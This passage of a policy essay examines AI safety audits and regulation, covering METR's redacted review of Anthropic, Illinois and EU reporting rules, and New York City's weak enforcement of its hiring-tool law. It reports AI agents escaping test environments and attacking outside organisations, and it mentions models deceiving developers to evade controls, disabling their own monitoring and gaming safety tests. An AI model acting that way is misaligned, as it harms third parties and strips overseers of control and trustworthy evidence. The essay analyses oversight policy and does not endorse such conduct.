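Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It kept the main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes, according to Mowshowitz, an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, so outsiders can't assess the report's answer to one of its most important questions.

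According to METR, Anthropic said the cuts removed confidential details that might help other AI developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, made the same argument and called the details commercially sensitive. Brinsa reports that he acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The reason for the redactions is credible, because publishing a method for making AI research faster could speed up the process that METR was worried about. But the redactions also protect Anthropic from competitors, and readers can't tell which purpose explains any particular cut. The redactions also limit what the published figures can prove. The published analysis allows anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's greater confidence in a figure near two rests partly on evidence that readers can't see. METR conceded that readers must rely on its judgment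 "much more than would be ideal".

One useful safeguard in METR's terms allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The Illinois law requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, but it doesn't require the auditor to state whether her conclusion depends on the redacted material, even though such a statement would reveal no secrets.

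The terms of an earlier review were worse, because Anthropic could have vetoed it altogether, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The company redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because a company can easily leave a report unredacted if the evaluator has learned few secrets.

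### The case for compulsory audits

Supporters of compulsory audits argue that companies should not assess their own safety. In the August risk report, for example, Anthropic chose wording that the private version only partly supported, and someone had to read both versions to notice. Opponents can reply that Anthropic gave that reader access without any law requiring it. In October, it went further and gave a METR team what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment.

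But a developer can withdraw an invitation, and a developer with something to hide is the least likely to issue one. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant deeper access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence what an evaluator examines and publishes. A law would at least require every large developer to hire an auditor, and its minimum terms would be public.

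Supporters also argue that some facts can't be published, so disclosure alone will never be enough. Anthropic accepts this point in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It says some safety information would help malicious users or competitors, so it lets evaluators see that information and publish reasoned conclusions. Government inspectors could instead read the same secrets, with legal powers that a private auditor lacks. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments should be the only ones to do this, because they may not have the expertise or speed. Governments and private auditors can also work together if the auditor investigates and the government reads the full report.

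### The case against, and the replies

**The tests are immature.** In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about auditing for the risk that humans lose control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and models may have learned to do well on existing tests. The companies' claims are also too vague to verify. For instance, Anthropic's August report claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that its models probably don't have harmful aims that the company has failed to notice, but auditors have no agreed test for this.

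Cotra would prefer investigators to work like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, researchers with no stake in the industry could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators do good work. Six weeks after she wrote this, her employer published a report that left out most of its key evidence, which shows how hard the standard is to meet when the evidence is commercially valuable.

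Her objection is persuasive against audits that certify a model as safe. It is less persuasive against the Illinois audit, which mainly checks whether a company did what it promised. If the framework requires a risk assessment before extensive internal use, an auditor can compare the date of the assessment with the date that use began. Auditors can also attack a company's monitoring systems and count how often the attacks succeed, as METR has done, without first determining what goals the models have.

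**Auditors may leak secrets.** An evaluator that works with several developers is an attractive target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. Working on the developer's premises, as Illinois allows, reduces this risk. Auditors will still remember what they read, so confidentiality agreements and limits on their next jobs also matter.

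**Audits take money and time.** METR's two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. Even at $1 million per person-year, that is roughly $500,000, or 0.1% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A full audit would cost more, and the developer's own researchers and lawyers would also have to spend time on it. But the threshold exempts small companies, and large ones can probably afford the audits. OpenAI supported the Illinois law even though it will have to pay for them, which suggests that it finds the cost acceptable. Its support is weaker evidence that the audits will be demanding, because a developer that writes its own framework, picks its auditor and redacts the report can limit the risk an audit poses to it.

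**A weak audit creates false comfort.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison and argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit.

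METR's criticisms of the February and August reports show that it can reach conclusions Anthropic would not have chosen, but not what it would do if a finding threatened a major release, or whether Anthropic would let it stay afterwards. Law answers Gyges's point about authority better than METR's good record does. The Illinois statute requires a developer to have an auditor but doesn't prevent it from replacing a troublesome one. The statute could offer more protection by requiring the developer to report every dismissal, with reasons, to the attorney general and by letting the dismissed auditor respond.

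## What regulators do with the reports

A report to an attorney general is useful only if someone in the office reads it. Most AI laws specify in detail what companies must report but don't specify what officials must do with the reports.

| Document | Where it goes | Who must read it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file for the hiring tool (EU) | Stays with the vendor until an authority asks | Nobody |
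| Safety report on a general-purpose model (EU code of practice) | The AI Office | Nobody, though the Office may monitor compliance |
| Bias audit summary (New York City) | The employer's own website | Nobody |
| Audit report on a large frontier developer (Illinois) | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general, redacted | Nobody |
| Report of a critical safety incident (Illinois) | The same two offices | Both offices |

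The Illinois General Assembly requires officials to review incident reports from developers but lets them decide whether to review those from the public.

### How an EU authority would investigate the hiring tool

Each EU country names the market surveillance authorities that enforce the AI Act. Italy gave most of this work to its National Cybersecurity Agency, which presumably knows more about hacking than about hiring. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, a rejected applicant in Milan could complain to it, and so could a trade union or a rival vendor. The agency can also start an investigation without a complaint. It would probably proceed like this:

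1. It asks the vendor for the technical file and the logs.
2. It examines the training, validation and test data, remotely if necessary.
3. It tests the tool. EU product-safety law lets authorities buy a product under a cover identity and take it apart, so an inspector could pose as an employer and submit fictitious CVs.
4. It asks for the source code, if it still needs to. It must give reasons, and it must first have found that tests and checks based on the data and documents can't settle the question.
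5. If the tool breaks the rules, the agency orders the vendor to fix it, normally within 15 working days at most. If the vendor doesn't, the agency can ban the tool or take it off the market.
6. It informs the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the other countries must act against the tool too.

The limit on source code matters less than it may seem, because a tool that learned from old applications has its biases in its data and trained parameters. The code mostly shows how the vendor trained it. The agency's harder problem is knowing which of thousands of tools to investigate.

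### Incident reports

Companies can alert the authorities themselves by reporting incidents, and several laws require them to.

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
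| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

Under the EU rule, a hiring tool that unlawfully disadvantages women could be a serious incident, because equal treatment is a fundamental right. The deadline for reporting it starts when the vendor becomes aware of it. A crash or a death is hard to miss, but bias in a ranking only shows up when someone compares the groups. A vendor that tests every month may therefore have to report bias that a careless competitor may never find or report.

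Illinois's definition is narrow in a different way. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A third category covers catastrophes with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state might not have required a report on the best-known AI safety incident of the year, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody is known to have been hurt. The break-in would have counted only under the fourth category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and only if it had materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

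An Illinois incident report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The public can't obtain it through a records request. From January 2029, the state will publish an annual summary of the incidents without naming the companies.

### How New York City enforced Local Law 144

New York City has the longest record of enforcement by a regulator that waits for others to find the problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced its hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

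The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The state auditors called the city's 311 hotline to test how it handled complaints, and only 3 of their 12 calls went to the right place, according to the same post. DLA Piper likewise reports that 75% were misrouted. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline referred one caller to the employer accused of breaking the law.

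Few applicants probably knew enough to complain. Misrouting alone can't explain why only two complaints were received. If a quarter of complaints got through, people attempted about eight. Even if only one in twenty got through, they attempted about forty, in a city with millions of workers.

The department checked 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The state auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality and independence of the audits, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Nobody has since established whether the companies broke the law, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences of opinion. DLA Piper reports that the department had a formal workbook for such reviews and didn't use it. The department also didn't consult the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

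The department also chose companies in a way that would have missed any employer that ignored the law completely. It took the names from publications by Cornell University researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits.

The department's commissioner had already told the city council in June 2025 that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She added that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would keep taking an "education-first approach". Six months later, the comptroller's test calls showed that the number of complaints meant little.

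### What the city agreed to change

The department accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking, staff training, and advice from the technology office. It also agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

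The department declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The first reason is circular, because a department that doesn't look for violations will have little evidence of them. The second is fair, since the city gave the department a technical law and no money to enforce it. The refusals also make the department's promises less useful, because a better hotline won't help applicants who don't know they have anything to complain about.

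The department has changed a lot since then. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), became commissioner in January 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

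Enforcement of the hiring law itself is harder to find. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists the department's main actions up to April, and none concerns automated hiring. The list includes a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties, plus nearly $1 million in restitution, against an employment agency that charged job-seekers illegal fees. This suggests the department can act for job-seekers when they know what happened to them.

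### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Regulators learned of the most serious recent incidents from the companies involved. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both disclosures came shortly before the European Commission gained its main powers over general-purpose models on 2 August.

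Those powers let the Commission demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies if the developer refuses access for testing or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

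In October the Commission asked both companies for details of the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as the first test of the new powers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. As of 6 December, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

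The case may depend on whether the Act applies at all, which lawyers dispute, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the companies can answer that they meant the tests to run in closed environments and the agents got out. The Commission's better argument may be Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. That wording would mean little if everything before release were exempt. If the companies win, though, the EU would have almost no power over incidents that begin inside AI companies, as both of these did.

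The FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The inquiry began in the summer, when the companies were disclosing the incidents, but the FTC hasn't said whether the disclosures prompted it.

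The FTC doesn't need an AI law, and no research exemption limits it, because it enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It would have to show, for example, that a company misled customers about its safeguards, or that its conduct caused them substantial injury they couldn't avoid. A company whose agent breaks into another company's servers may have done neither. The FTC also can't normally fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It usually obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it, as it did with Facebook. The FTC therefore has wider jurisdiction than the Commission but a weaker sanction.

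### How the law punishes false reports

A company that lies in a report commits a separate offence from the one it may be hiding. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for giving a national authority or a notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. The maximum for breaking the rules on high-risk systems is higher, so a dishonest vendor might risk lying to avoid it. A small hiring vendor with €20 million in turnover could be fined €600,000 if it admits that its tool breaks the rules. If it lies and the authority finds out, it could be fined €800,000 for both offences. On these figures alone, lying carries a lower expected fine unless the chance of discovery is above 75%. Authorities can reduce this incentive to lie, because they must take cooperation into account when they set a fine.

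Illinois bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller one seems to face no fine under the statute. Only the attorney general can sue. Large developers must also file a yearly statement listing their business names, offices, main owners and contacts, and can be made to pay $1,000 for each day they leave false information in it.

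The ban doesn't apply to a statement that a developer made in good faith, as long as the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that a new model can't help with cyberattacks, but its engineers tested an earlier version. If the managers didn't know this, they acted in good faith, but a court might still find it unreasonable that nobody checked the version number.

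Some defence of this kind is necessary because predictions about AI risk are often wrong, and developers who faced a fine for every honest mistake would publish as little as they could. But it also makes a carefully worded statement very hard to punish. In August, for example, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its progress "not yet by a factor of 2", when its private estimate was just below two. A prosecutor would have to argue that the statement was misleading even though it was literally true, and the company could reply that it had reported its best estimate.

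### Whether sanctions discourage reporting

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents and now face inquiries on two continents. Other developers may conclude it is safer to keep quiet. The disclosures were not entirely voluntary, because Hugging Face could have announced the break-in itself. Developers are more tempted to stay silent when there is no outside victim to reveal the incident, as when an agent disables its own monitoring and does nothing else.

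Suppose a report would cost a developer $5 million in legal fees and lost business, and a hidden incident has a one-in-five chance of coming out. If it comes out, the developer pays the $5 million anyway, plus a penalty for hiding it. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the penalty is above $20 million. A first penalty in Illinois can't exceed $1 million. A developer with €1 billion in turnover could face a €30 million penalty in the EU.

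Regulators can raise the penalties for concealment or make it safer for companies to be honest. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from punishment if it meets certain conditions. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA within ten days usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was not deliberate and involved no crime or accident. NASA runs the scheme because pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports, and it receives about 100,000 a year. Nobody knows exactly how many accidents the scheme has prevented, but regulators would not have heard of most of these mistakes without it.

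The best evidence on companies comes from pollution regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In a 2008 study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement, and if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. Sanctions and immunity therefore seem to work together, since a company has little reason to report itself if it doesn't expect an inspection. The study was observational, though, and facilities that attract inspectors may also have more violations to report.

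For AI, a sensible safe harbour would cover incidents that a company reports promptly and before anyone else has found them. It would reduce or cancel the regulator's fine but wouldn't stop injured people from suing, and it would exclude deliberate or repeated violations. The EU has a weak version, in which authorities setting a fine must consider whether the company itself reported the violation. Because this doesn't guarantee a lower fine, a cautious lawyer may still advise against reporting.

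Connecticut has adopted a modest form of protection for companies that test their systems for bias. From October 2027, courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, but using an automated tool is not a defence (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). This gives employers a reason to look for bias without excusing them for what they find. This kind of protection also partly offsets a problem in the EU, where the reporting duty falls mainly on companies that test.

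### What a regulator needs

New York City's department had no list of employers that use automated hiring tools, so it had to get one from researchers. A central register would fix this, but only if companies couldn't stay off it by failing to report. The city has also relied on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, and City & State (2026) reports that a state audit criticised it for this. For hiring tools, the city could require vendors to file lists of their customers, since there are far fewer vendors than employers and vendors know who their customers are.

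With a fixed format, the city could also catch many errors without staff time. An online form could reject an impact ratio above 1 or a missing date, both frequent errors in the published audits. The machine-readable summaries that Illinois requires have no common fields, so officials there may still have to read each one.

Software can't judge whether an auditor was independent or a sample was suitable, and the department missed problems of both kinds. The department needs a few people who can read an audit critically, and it has to use them. New York's technology office was available throughout, but the department seldom consulted it. The EU has a similar problem if the authority that receives complaints about hiring tools specialises in cybersecurity.

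Even an expert can't learn much from a summary without the underlying records. The department's commissioner could subpoena those records, and the department could then recalculate the ratios. It could also follow the EU's example and test tools with fictitious CVs. The Commission has the legal power to run its own tests on frontier models, but whether it can do so before a release may depend on how the dispute over the research exemption is resolved.

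Most of all, regulators need to choose some of their targets at random. New York's department still hasn't committed to looking for violations beyond those raised in complaints. If one covered employer in ten were breaking the law, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. Sampling every year would also show whether compliance was improving, which the department can't learn from two complaints in two years.
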